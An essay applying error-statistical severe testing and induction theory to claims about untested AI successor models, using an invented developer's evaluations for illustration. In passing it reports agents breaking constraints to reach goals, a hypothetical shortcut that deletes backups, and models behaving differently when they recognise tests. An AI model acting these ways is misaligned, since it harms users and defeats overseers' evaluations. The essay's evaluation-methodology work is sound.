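# Severe testing and the warrant for claims about untested AI models

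## Claims about AI models that have not been tested

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but some decisions about a model must be made before it can be tested. A company decides whether to train its next model, and how well to guard the computers that will hold it, before that model exists. Regulators also write rules for models that nobody has built. In these cases, people reason from the models they have already tested. Whether they reason well depends partly on facts about AI and partly on an old problem in the philosophy of science, which is what justifies drawing conclusions about an unexamined case from examined ones.

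A *successor claim* is a statement about an AI model made before anyone has tested that model, such as "the next model will stay below this danger threshold". The model it describes is the *successor*, and the earlier model that was tested is the *predecessor*.

Safety engineers already argue this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the arguments used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one pattern, the premise is "System X is similar to System Y, which is safe" and the conclusion is that X is safe. The paper's example is a medical diagnosis tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too. The European Union's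 code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How developers build and test a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples the developer supplies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such models into stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes a very large body of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. Its average error at predicting the next piece of text is the *training loss*. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised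 chips and produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer refines the base model, for instance by training it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

*Compute* is computing power, which developers usually measure as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training, so one training run can produce many checkpoints, each a working model. Most earlier progress came from larger training runs. During 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model generates intermediate steps before its answer. Two models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in ability.

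An *evaluation* is a procedure that measures what a model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). A *danger threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has committed to act, for instance by adding safeguards. Developers write these commitments into safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI classified its model GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, which triggered deployment safeguards and a restricted access programme. GPT-5.5 had completed TLO, a demanding test of cyberattack skill, in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in 6 of 10, but this activated no protocol because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A claim that a model will stay "below the threshold" therefore has no definite meaning until someone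 specifies the threshold, the test and the testing conditions.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and propensities

Take an invented developer, Larkfield. It has finished a model, Heron 1, with 10²⁵ operations of pretraining compute, and it is planning Heron 2, which will have the same design and ten times the compute. Larkfield has run three evaluations on Heron 1:

- In 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks, Heron 1 succeeded 4 times. Larkfield's danger threshold is 20.
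- Given 100 faulty programs, Heron 1 repaired 60.
- In 500 office tasks that a forbidden shortcut would have made easier, Heron 1 took the shortcut 5 times.

Training of Heron 2 has not begun, but Larkfield would like to make a claim of each sort about it. The claim that Heron 2 will succeed in fewer than 20 of the break-ins is an *upper bound* on what it will be able to do. The claim that it will repair at least 60 of the programs is a *lower bound* on what it will be able to do. The claim that it will take the shortcut in at most 1 per cent of tasks is a *propensity claim*, which is about what it will tend to do.

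A lower bound on what a model can do is easier to establish than an upper bound. A success shows that the model has an ability, whereas a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the prompt or tools that would have brought it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. An upper bound is therefore hard to establish even for Heron 1, before anyone extends it to Heron 2. A lower bound for Heron 1 has stronger evidence behind it, but it may still not hold for Heron 2, because training on new material can erode an old skill.

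Propensities behave differently again. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, bring out the difference with a formula from the theory of educational testing. For a capability, the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the probability of success depends on the gap between them. That probability is one half when θ equals b, and it always increases with θ. An upper bound on Heron 2's θ would therefore limit its probability of success at every break-in of known difficulty.

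Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a propensity by multiplying two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the propensity lies within a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. The researchers shifted the propensities of models from six families and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is evidence that a propensity measured on some tasks can predict a model's behaviour on others, but it doesn't show whether measurements of one model apply to another.

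An average can also hide what matters about a propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a few strong deviations may change the overall verdict on a trait like safety. If Heron 1 had deleted a customer's backups in one of its five shortcuts, the 1 per cent figure would offer little reassurance. A propensity claim also has to cover the situations in which people will use the model, which are far more varied than 500 office tasks.

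### Four kinds of successor

How far a result can travel depends on what changed between the two models. Larkfield might produce any of the following after Heron 1.

| Kind of successor | What stays the same | What changes | Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | The design and the training run | The amount of training so far | Heron 1 after two more weeks of the same post-training |
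| Retrained variant | The base model | The post-training | Heron Desk, which Larkfield makes from Heron 1's base model for customer service |
| Scaled-up model | The design and the method | Size, data or compute | Heron 2, with ten times the compute |
| Model made by a new method | Perhaps only the developer and some data | The architecture or the way of training | Kestrel, with a new architecture |

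Olmo 3, a family of open models, includes real examples of the first two rows. Its developers released what *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the entire "model flow", including the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two lines of post-training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. A third applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore compare several models that share one pretraining run.

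A small change to a model can have a large effect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) draws on experiments in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of compute were enough to remove a model's safety training. Heron Desk could share every step of pretraining with Heron 1 and still behave much worse. Scaled-up models pose a different problem. Developers can predict the training loss before they train, but some abilities appear abruptly with scale, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. If developers use a new method, even their prediction of the loss is in doubt, because the earlier models may no longer be the right ones to extrapolate from.

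Real releases combine these kinds of change. A company may enlarge a model, change its data and rework its post-training, then release the result under the old name with a higher version number. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) warns that product names and version families do not establish continuity between two systems, and that shared training can make their results dependent on each other without preserving behaviour from one to the other.

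### The inference in standard form

Larkfield's reasoning has this form:

1. The predecessor passed test T.
2. The successor relates to the predecessor in way R.
3. Therefore, the successor has property P.

For the upper bound, T is the set of 40 break-ins, and a model passes if it succeeds in fewer than 20 of them. R is "same design, ten times the compute", and P is the property of succeeding in fewer than 20.

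The first premise already contains some interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate the measurement (a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems) from its interpretation (the system is proficient at competition algebra) and from the further claims people make (the system reasons at a human level). They ask for more support the further a claim goes beyond the measurement. "Heron 1 succeeded 4 times in 40" is a measurement, "Heron 1 lacks the skill to break into networks" is an interpretation of it, and any statement about Heron 2 goes even further beyond the measurement.

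The argument depends more on the second premise. The fact that Heron 2 will have the same design and more compute does not by itself support any conclusion about break-ins. Larkfield must also assume that models related in this way stay on the same side of the threshold. This is an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an assumption that a reasoner must add to a test result before the conclusion follows. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where Hilary Putnam stressed that a theory makes no predictions without auxiliary statements about the case in hand. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) takes up his further suggestion that scientists will revise the auxiliary statements before they give up the theory. Larkfield would face a similar choice if Heron 2 succeeded in 25 break-ins. The company could reject its assumption about how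 the models are related, or it could decide that its testers had underrated Heron 1.

How strongly a test result supports a claim about an untested model depends on R, the link between the two models. Four successes in 40 would be a good reason to expect a low score from a checkpoint saved an hour later, a much weaker reason to expect one from Heron 2, and perhaps hardly any reason to expect one from Kestrel. Larkfield could repeat the break-ins on Heron 1 a thousand times and learn its success rate very precisely, yet know no more about how Heron 2 relates to it. Reynolds makes a similar point about sample size, that twenty outputs from one model build are a sample of one system, not twenty.

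Reynolds traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and first examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Larkfield's version needs no invented word. One hypothesis is that models of the Heron design are poor at break-ins, and another is that they are poor at break-ins below 5 × 10²⁵ operations of compute and good at them above. Heron 1 fits both, but the two hypotheses lead to different predictions about Heron 2, at 10²⁶ operations.

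*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute HAI, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. With a successor claim they never match completely, because the claim concerns one model and the test another. In Reynolds's scheme, a result carries over only if the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period all match, or if someone supplies a separately supported bridge. Larkfield can promise to use the same break-ins, tools and scoring for Heron 2, but the object and the period will still differ.

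The linking premise can also be false. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which tested whether an agent would break constraints to get a result. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Some of these shifts could be noise, but the two largest increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, are hard to explain by sampling error. "A newer release in the same family" is therefore a poor choice of R for a propensity claim, though a narrower relation might do better.

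### What would warrant the conclusion

An inference has *warrant* when its premises, together with whatever else the reasoner is entitled to assume, give good reason to believe its conclusion. Larkfield might guess correctly that Heron 2 will stay below the threshold without having warrant for saying so, or it might reason well and still be wrong. David Hume raised the general problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as saying that the step from "all observed instances of A have been B" to "the next instance of A will be B" presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume held that no argument could establish this without circularity. Three later accounts of evidence would each treat Larkfield's inference differently.

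On Deborah Mayo's account, *error statistics*, data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test could have exposed the claim's errors. Mayo calls this severity, and it is measured by the probability that the test would have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. An error statistician would ask Larkfield how probable a worse result would have been if Heron 2 were going to cross the threshold. Because the test was run on Heron 1, she would also ask what Larkfield has done to find errors in the linking premise.

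In *Bayesian confirmation*, evidence supports a claim by raising its probability. The rule is p(H | E) = p(E | H) p(H) / p(E), where H is the claim that Heron 2 will stay below the threshold, E is Heron 1's result, and p(H) is the probability of the claim before that result. The strength of the support depends on how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false, which in turn depends on how Larkfield thinks the two models are related. Heron 1's result changes the probability of the claim a lot if Larkfield thinks the models' abilities are closely related, and not at all if it thinks they are unrelated. The simplest way to relate them is to assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so Heron 2 counts as one more case like the earlier ones.

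John Norton's *material theory of induction* holds that facts about the particular domain, rather than universal rules, license inductive inferences. On this view, Larkfield needs a fact about models of this design that makes it reasonable to extrapolate a break-in score across a tenfold increase in compute. Without such a fact, no general formula can justify the inference. Larkfield would also have to establish the fact without first testing Heron 2, a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

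## What makes a test severe on the error-statistical view

Mayo developed error statistics to judge claims about things people have tested, so severity is easiest to understand by considering Heron 1 before Heron 2.

### A weak requirement and a strong one

Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, starts from the minimal principle that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done little or nothing that would have exposed its flaws. Suppose Larkfield wants to claim that Heron 1 lacks the knowledge needed to make a chemical weapon. Its testers ask for a recipe once, and the model refuses. The refusal is consistent with the claim, but it is no evidence about whether Heron 1 has that knowledge, because a model that had it and was trained to refuse such requests would also have refused.

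In *Error Statistics*, Mayo and Spanos (2011) call this the weak severity principle and add a stronger one. If a claim passes a test that very probably would have exposed its falsity, the result is good evidence for it. In their example, George weighs himself on several scales before and after a stay in Paris. No scale shows a change, although each easily registers the added weight when he picks up a 0.1-pound potato. If George had gained a pound, every scale would have to be wrong about his weight while working on known weights. We can infer that any gain is smaller than the scales can detect.

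The word "severity" comes from Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they test it severely. Popper thought that surviving such tests shows only how a theory has done so far and gives no warrant for relying on it. Mayo wants such a warrant, and she takes the tools for it from the statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson devised around 1930, which control how often a procedure leads to error. In 1955, Neyman warned against treating a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it, if the test had little chance of detecting that the hypothesis was wrong.

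Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, put the requirement as two conditions. A claim H passes a severe test with result x₀ if:

1. x₀ agrees with H, and
2. had H been false, the test would very probably have given a result that fits H less well than x₀ does.

Heron 1's refusal meets the first condition and fails the second.

### The formula

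When a claim says that some quantity μ is no greater than a value μ₁, Mayo and Spanos calculate its severity as

SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = P(d(X) > d(x₀); μ = μ₁).

Here d(x₀) is how high the observed result was, and d(X) is how high another result from the same procedure might have been. The semicolon means "calculated on the assumption that". The formula uses μ₁ because that is the hardest false value to detect. If μ were higher, a worse result would be even more probable.

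In Mayo and Spanos's worked example, a laboratory averages 100 measurements of a quantity that should not exceed 12, such as a level of lead in blood. The average has a standard error of 0.2, and the laboratory reports an excess only if the average is above 12.4. The average is 12.3. An optimist, called Ms Rosy, concludes that the true mean is at most 12.1. But if the mean were 12.1, an average above 12.3 would occur only 16 per cent of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of 0.16. The claim that the mean is at most 13 passes with a severity of 0.9997. Because the same test and data give the two claims different severities, Mayo and Spanos assign severity to a test, a result and a claim taken together, rather than to the test alone.

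### No successes in 100 tasks

Now let Larkfield give Heron 1 100 tasks in dangerous chemistry, and let it complete none. Larkfield claims that the model's success rate on such tasks is below 3 per cent. A worse result for this claim would be one success or more. If the rate were exactly 3 per cent, Heron 1 would fail any one task with probability 0.97 and all 100 with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.05. The severity of the claim is therefore

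1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The claim that the rate is below 1 per cent has a much lower severity, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A model that succeeded at 1 task in 100 on average would still fail all 100 more than a third of the time. Larkfield would need 299 tasks without a success to give the 1 per cent claim a severity of 0.95.

The same calculation works if Heron 1 completes one or two tasks:

| Claim about the success rate | 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes |
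|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Below 3 per cent | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Below 2 per cent | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Below 1 per cent | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Mayo and Spanos suggest reporting several such benchmarks instead of a single verdict, because knowing which claims the data do not support is as useful as knowing which they do. If a regulator cares about a rate of 1 per cent, a clean result on 100 tasks is weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

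### Power, p-values, confidence levels and probability

Severity is easy to confuse with several older quantities, partly because the numbers sometimes coincide.

*Power* is the probability that a test will raise the alarm if a problem of a given size exists. Suppose Larkfield decided in advance to raise the alarm at three or more successes. If the true success rate is 3 per cent, that rule has a power of 0.58, whether Heron 1 then completes two tasks or none. Severity takes the actual result into account, so it rises from 0.58 with two successes to 0.95 with none. When no alarm goes off, the power is the lowest severity the claim can have. When the alarm does go off, a test with high power to detect small problems provides poor evidence of a large one. Mayo and Spanos compare such a test to a net fine enough to catch one-inch guppies, because a catch in that net is poor evidence of a nine-inch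 fish.

Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, objects to the common description of severity as power recalculated at the observed result. He grants that the two formulas are identical when the test raises no alarm and sum to one when it does, so this objection is about what the numbers mean. His other objection matters more in practice: power against a fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows, but severity need not. If Heron 1's true rate were exactly 3 per cent, the false claim "below 3 per cent" would reach a severity of 0.95 up to about 5 per cent of the time, whether Larkfield used 100 tasks or 100,000. Glymour concludes that testers must require higher severity as samples grow. But his result holds for a true value exactly on the boundary. If the true rate were 4 per cent, the chance of the false claim passing would shrink towards zero with more tasks, even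 if the threshold stayed at 0.95.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if a chosen hypothesis is true. For the hypothesis that Heron 1's rate is 3 per cent or more, the p-value is about 0.05, which is one minus the severity of the opposite claim. But the p-value applies only to the hypothesis the tester chose, and does not measure how far the truth lies from it. The severity column for 0 successes, by contrast, covers four claims.

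A *confidence level* is the share of cases in which the intervals a procedure produces contain the true value. From 0 successes in 100, the usual procedure gives a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 2.95 per cent. The interval doesn't distinguish among the values inside it, although the data are much stronger evidence against rates near 3 per cent than against rates near 1 per cent. Mayo and Spanos also reject the usual reason for trusting such procedures, that the procedures seldom err in the long run. They imagine a student who scores very high on a hard exam. A teacher who always infers mastery from such scores will rarely be wrong, but the reason to believe that this student has mastered the material is that the student would have been very unlikely to score so high without mastering it.

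Popper's own measure of severity is different again. As Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, sets it out, it is

p(e, hb) / p(e, b),

the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. Suppose the hypothesis is that Heron 1's rate is 0.1 per cent, which makes a clean result 90 per cent probable, and that chemists would otherwise have put the probability of a clean result at 20 per cent. Popper's measure is then 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. Popper also asked for evidence that was improbable beforehand and for a serious rival theory that predicted something else. None of this depends on how the testers came by the evidence. If Larkfield had tried several sets of tasks and published only the best result, Popper's figure would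 still be 4.5.

A severity of 0.95 does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true. That probability would depend on how likely the claim was before the test, which severity does not take into account, and some critics call this omission a fallacy. Mayo replies that a claim can be probable without having been well tested, and that her account measures how well it has been tested. The probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to one, so if one is improbable the other is probable, but Mayo and Spanos note that both can fail to pass with high severity. A low severity for "below 1 per cent" therefore does not mean that Larkfield has found a rate above 1 per cent.

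### What the 0.95 takes for granted

The calculation treats Heron 1's test as 100 draws from a bag in which 3 per cent of the balls are red. A real evaluation can differ from this in several ways, each of which changes the probability that the test would have detected a capable model.

The tasks may not be independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 problems, each in five slightly different wordings, and a model that solves a problem in one wording solves it in all five. Larkfield then has 20 independent chances to see a success. The severity of "below 3 per cent" is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46.

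The tasks in a test may also be unrepresentative. Suppose half of the chemistry tasks that matter take days of planning, and Larkfield's set contains none of these because they cost too much to run. If Heron 1 could complete none of the short tasks and 10 per cent of the long ones, its overall rate would be 5 per cent, but it would score zero on Larkfield's set every time. The test has no chance of detecting Heron 1's ability on long tasks, however many short tasks are added.

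*Elicitation*, drawing out a model's abilities through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training, may also fall short. If Heron 1 completes only a third of the tasks it could complete with full elicitation, a true rate of 3 per cent will appear as 1 per cent in the test. The severity of "below 3 per cent" then falls from 0.95 to 0.63, although the recorded result is the same. Larkfield could restore the 0.95 by narrowing its claim to "below 3 per cent with these prompts and tools", but that claim is much less useful because a thief or an inventive customer may have better ones.

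Larkfield may also have selected the result. Suppose it ran three separate sets of 100 tasks, got successes on two of them, and published only the third. If the true success rate is 3 per cent, the probability that at least one of three sets contains no successes is about 0.14, so the severity of the published claim is 0.86. With ten sets to choose from, the severity falls to 0.61. Rubin gives the general rule that if a single test errs with probability α, the best of k independent attempts errs with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

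Most of these calculations need an exact figure for how much of a model's ability elicitation brought out, such as a third, and Larkfield probably doesn't have one. On Mayo's account, not knowing this figure does not entitle Larkfield to fall back on 0.95. If the testers cannot say how probable a worse result would have been, they have not shown that the claim passed a severe test.

### How error statisticians test the assumptions

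Mayo asks for an audit before anyone uses a formula to assess severity. The audit checks for selective reporting, violated statistical assumptions, and conclusions that go beyond what the statistics can support. To check the statistical assumptions, Mayo and Spanos test whether the model of the data is adequate, using different features of the same data from those that answer the main question. For example, if the results of a series of yes-or-no tasks are independent and the success rate is constant, the total number of successes contains all the information about that rate, so researchers can use the order of the results to check independence.

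One such check is the *runs test*. A run is an unbroken string of the same outcome. If Heron 1's results on the 100 faulty programs were independent, the 60 repairs and 40 failures should fall into about 49 runs, with a standard deviation of about 5. If similar programs stood next to each other in the list and Larkfield counted only 30 runs, the repairs would be clustered far more than expected by chance, and any severity calculated by assuming 100 independent trials would be wrong.

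According to Mayo and Spanos, too few runs show that something is wrong, but the cause could be dependence between tasks or a drifting success rate. A normal number of runs rules out only the departures that the runs test could have detected. They therefore recommend several checks that rely on different assumptions, for the same reason that George uses several scales.

The chemistry result is harder to check, because 100 failures form a single run whether or not the tasks are independent. Larkfield would have to look for clustering in something that varies, such as the number of steps Heron 1 completed in each task, or a stronger model's results on the same tasks.

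Elicitation needs a different kind of check, closer to George's potato. Larkfield could give testers a model that it knows can do some of the tasks, without telling them which ones, and see how many they find. If they find nearly all of them, a clean result for Heron 1 is stronger evidence that it can't do the tasks. The comparison is weaker than George's in one respect, because some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them, whereas weighing a potato doesn't change its weight.

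### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Selective reporting is an example of what Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls biasing selection effects, which are ways of selecting data or hypotheses that reduce a test's severity or make it impossible to assess. Choosing when to stop collecting data can do the same. Mayo and Spanos describe an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. This experimenter will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect, so the result is not evidence of one.

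Scoring decisions often threaten an evaluation's severity. Suppose Heron 1 completes three of the chemistry tasks. Larkfield's staff review those three and decide that one was too easy to count as dangerous, another had a faulty scoring script, and the answer to the third was available online. Each decision may be defensible. But if the staff look this closely only at tasks the model completed, and always find a reason to exclude them, the final count will be zero whatever Heron 1 can do, so the severity of "below 3 per cent" is also zero. They could avoid this by reviewing the failures just as closely, since some of those may also come from faulty scripts.

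On Mayo's view, a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can still pass severely if the procedure would probably not have led to the same conclusion were it false. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives the example of police who have no suspect and search an entire DNA database for a match to a sample from a crime scene. If false matches and false exclusions are both extremely rare, a match is strong evidence, because the search would almost certainly have excluded an innocent person. Mayo also recalls looking for a car whose tail fin fitted a dent in her 1976 Camaro. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and supported it, since hardly any other shape could have made it.

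### Whether preregistration makes severity easier to judge

*Preregistration* means filing a time-stamped plan of a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses before seeing the data. The methodologist Daniel Lakens and his colleagues defend it because it lets other people judge how severe a test was, and Mayo agrees. A reader who sees only Larkfield's one clean set of tasks will calculate 0.95, but a plan listing three sets would let that reader ask what happened to the other two.

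Rubin argues that this defence fails in two situations. The first is when "severity" means Popper's severity, which depends only on how the published hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge relate to each other. Other scientists can examine those relations without knowing what the researcher planned. Rubin is right about Popper's formula, but it is a poor reason for a company to test its own product without a plan. Popper relied on rival scientists to criticise a biased result, and they cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot access.

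His other argument is against Mayo's own account. Advocates of preregistration usually treat the plan as "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers depart from it for good reasons. For example, a researcher might plan one statistical test, find that the data violate its assumptions, and switch to another. Error probabilities describe what would happen over many repetitions, and different samples would call for different changes, many of them unforeseeable. Rubin concludes that these changes inflate the true error rate by an unknown amount, and that the plan does not help readers judge severity. In the surveys he collects from five fields, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans at least once.

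This argument seems too broad, because the formula 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ applies when a researcher runs k tests and announces a finding if any of them succeeds. If a researcher instead runs one test on each sample, chosen by a rule that ignores whether the finding will come out, the overall error rate is an average of the rates of the tests used. If each test errs 5 per cent of the time on the samples that call for it, so does the whole procedure. Rubin is still right that nobody can calculate an exact error rate when departures from the plan are unforeseen. But a rough estimate can be better than none, and readers who have the plan can at least see what changed.

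In *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, Lakens (2024) proposes judging each departure from the plan by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. When the claim is an upper bound on a dangerous ability, testers can often tell whether a departure raises or lowers severity. Suppose Larkfield's plan allows one attempt at each chemistry task, and its testers decide after a clean result to allow ten. If Heron 1 still completes nothing, the unplanned change has made the test more severe, because a capable model would have had more chances to succeed. If a short budget makes them drop the 20 tasks that are hardest to run, 80 clean results remain, and the severity of the claim "below 3 per cent" falls to 0.91. If they drop tasks because Heron 1 completed them, an outsider needs the plan to find out.

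## Whether a test of one model can probe a claim about the next

Every severity calculated so far belongs to a claim about Heron 1, the model that took the test. Larkfield also wants to use the 40 simulated break-ins to support a claim about Heron 2. A short argument concludes that it can't:

1. A result is evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false.
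2. Had the claim about Heron 2 been false, Heron 1 would still have got the same result.
3. Therefore, Heron 1's result is not evidence for the claim about Heron 2.

The first premise is Mayo's weak severity principle, so an error statistician has to accept it. The second looks obvious, because Heron 1 succeeded in 4 of the 40 break-ins before anyone began to train Heron 2, and nothing Heron 2 does later can change that. If the argument works, Larkfield has not tested its claim about Heron 2 at all, however carefully it tested Heron 1.

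### What "had the claim been false" means

Philosophers often assess a statement about what would have happened if something were true by imagining the possible world most like ours in which it is true. Mayo's *Sensitivity and Severity* discusses a paper by Georgi Gardiner and Brian Zaharatos that compares severity with *sensitivity*, a condition on knowledge. Epistemologists often define a person's belief as sensitive if the person does not hold it in the nearest possible worlds where it is false. The world most like ours in which Heron 2 crosses the threshold is presumably one where everything went the same way up to Heron 1's test and something unexpected happened afterwards. On this reading, the second premise is true.

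But the same reading would rule out almost any inference about the future. Suppose engineers put 40 tonnes on a bridge today, the bridge holds, and they infer that it will hold 40 tonnes tomorrow. In the most similar possible world where it collapses under that load tomorrow, it still held today and something damaged it overnight. If that possibility made today's test worthless, no past observation could be evidence about a later event.

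Mayo takes the counterfactual from the *sampling distribution*, not from possible worlds. The sampling distribution gives the probabilities of a test's possible results under an assumption about the process that produced the data. Larkfield therefore has to ask how probable a worse result from Heron 1 would have been, assuming that Heron 2 will succeed at least 50 per cent of the time. An assumption about Heron 2 alone gives no probability for any result from Heron 1, so Larkfield also needs an auxiliary hypothesis that links the two models' success rates.

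Suppose it assumes that ten times the compute will raise the success rate by at most 30 percentage points. If Heron 2 is going to succeed half the time, Heron 1 must already succeed at least 20 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of 20 per cent would get more than 4 successes in 40 with a probability of 0.92, so the claim that Heron 2 will stay below 50 per cent passes with a severity of 0.92. Other limits on the gain lead to very different figures:

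| Largest gain Larkfield allows for | Lowest rate for Heron 1 if Heron 2 reaches 50 per cent | Severity of "Heron 2 will stay below 50 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30 per cent | 0.997 |
| 30 points | 20 per cent | 0.92 |
| 35 points | 15 per cent | 0.74 |
| 40 points | 10 per cent | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0 per cent | 0 |

Heron 1's result is the same in every row. If Larkfield sets no limit, the argument's second premise is true, because Heron 1 could have no skill at break-ins and Heron 2 could still reach 50 per cent. If there is a limit, the premise may be false, because a Heron 2 that crossed the threshold would have had a more capable predecessor.

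Larkfield can't simply assume a limit, though, since the test of Heron 1 did not probe it. Mayo (2010), in *Learning from Error*, holds that when data severely test one claim but do not probe another, the two claims joined together have minimal severity. Her example joins general relativity to the claim that a drug makes rats lose weight, which no measurement of starlight could test. Larkfield reaches its conclusion about Heron 2 by joining a well-tested claim about Heron 1 to an untested one about the effect of compute.

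The argument for "no" therefore works against anyone who relies on Heron 1's result alone. But Mayo distinguishes what one set of data warrants from what all the available evidence warrants, and she allows a single test to combine several experiments. If Larkfield had other evidence that severely tested the limit on the gain, that evidence and Heron 1's result could together severely test the claim about Heron 2.

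### Chalmers's objection and Mayo's reply

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about scientific theories, which also cover cases nobody has examined. Alan Chalmers, in *The Life of Theory in the New Experimentalism* (2010), places Mayo among the "new experimentalists", who think science progresses by accumulating experimental discoveries that do not depend on high-level theory. He objects, in a passage Mayo quotes in her reply, that if only severe tests can warrant a claim, no theory is warranted. A theory's content always goes beyond the evidence for it, so it could pass its tests and still be wrong about other cases. Chalmers thinks this is true even of low-level experimental laws.

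Chalmers concludes that severity is too strict a standard and proposes an *argument from coincidence* instead. Scientists may accept a theory that fits a wide variety of otherwise unconnected phenomena, provided they did not adjust it to fit, because the fit would be an amazing coincidence if the theory were false. The philosopher Alan Musgrave also argues for a less strict standard in *Error and Inference*, the book that contains the exchange, according to Adam La Caze's review.

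Chalmers's standard would not help Larkfield much. Suppose Heron 1 does badly on tests of break-ins, finding flaws in software and writing malicious code. The hypothesis that Heron models are poor at cyberattacks fits all three results, but so does the hypothesis that only Heron models of Heron 1's size are. In her reply to Chalmers, *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, Mayo requires varied tests to check each other, as George's scales do. Larkfield's three tests can't check each other for the effect of size, because they were all run on the same model.

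Mayo denies that severity requires certainty. A critic can always insist that a hypothesis is false and that some unnamed rival, which Mayo calls a "rigged" alternative, accounts for the results of every test the hypothesis has passed. Anyone who accepted such objections would have to reject true hypotheses along with false ones, and could never discover that any hypothesis was right. Mayo also gives an example of a warranted inference beyond the data. Well-designed studies of how high exposure to radioactive materials affects blood vessels are evidence about anyone similarly exposed in future. The inference depends on conditions staying roughly the same, which researchers can check.

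This reply works well for a checkpoint of Heron 1 saved an hour after the tested one. Larkfield can check that the design, training data and method have not changed, and a critic who still objects that the checkpoint might differ for some unknown reason is rigging the alternative. But a critic of the claim about Heron 2 can point out that the compute will change, and that the claim could fail because some abilities have appeared abruptly with scale.

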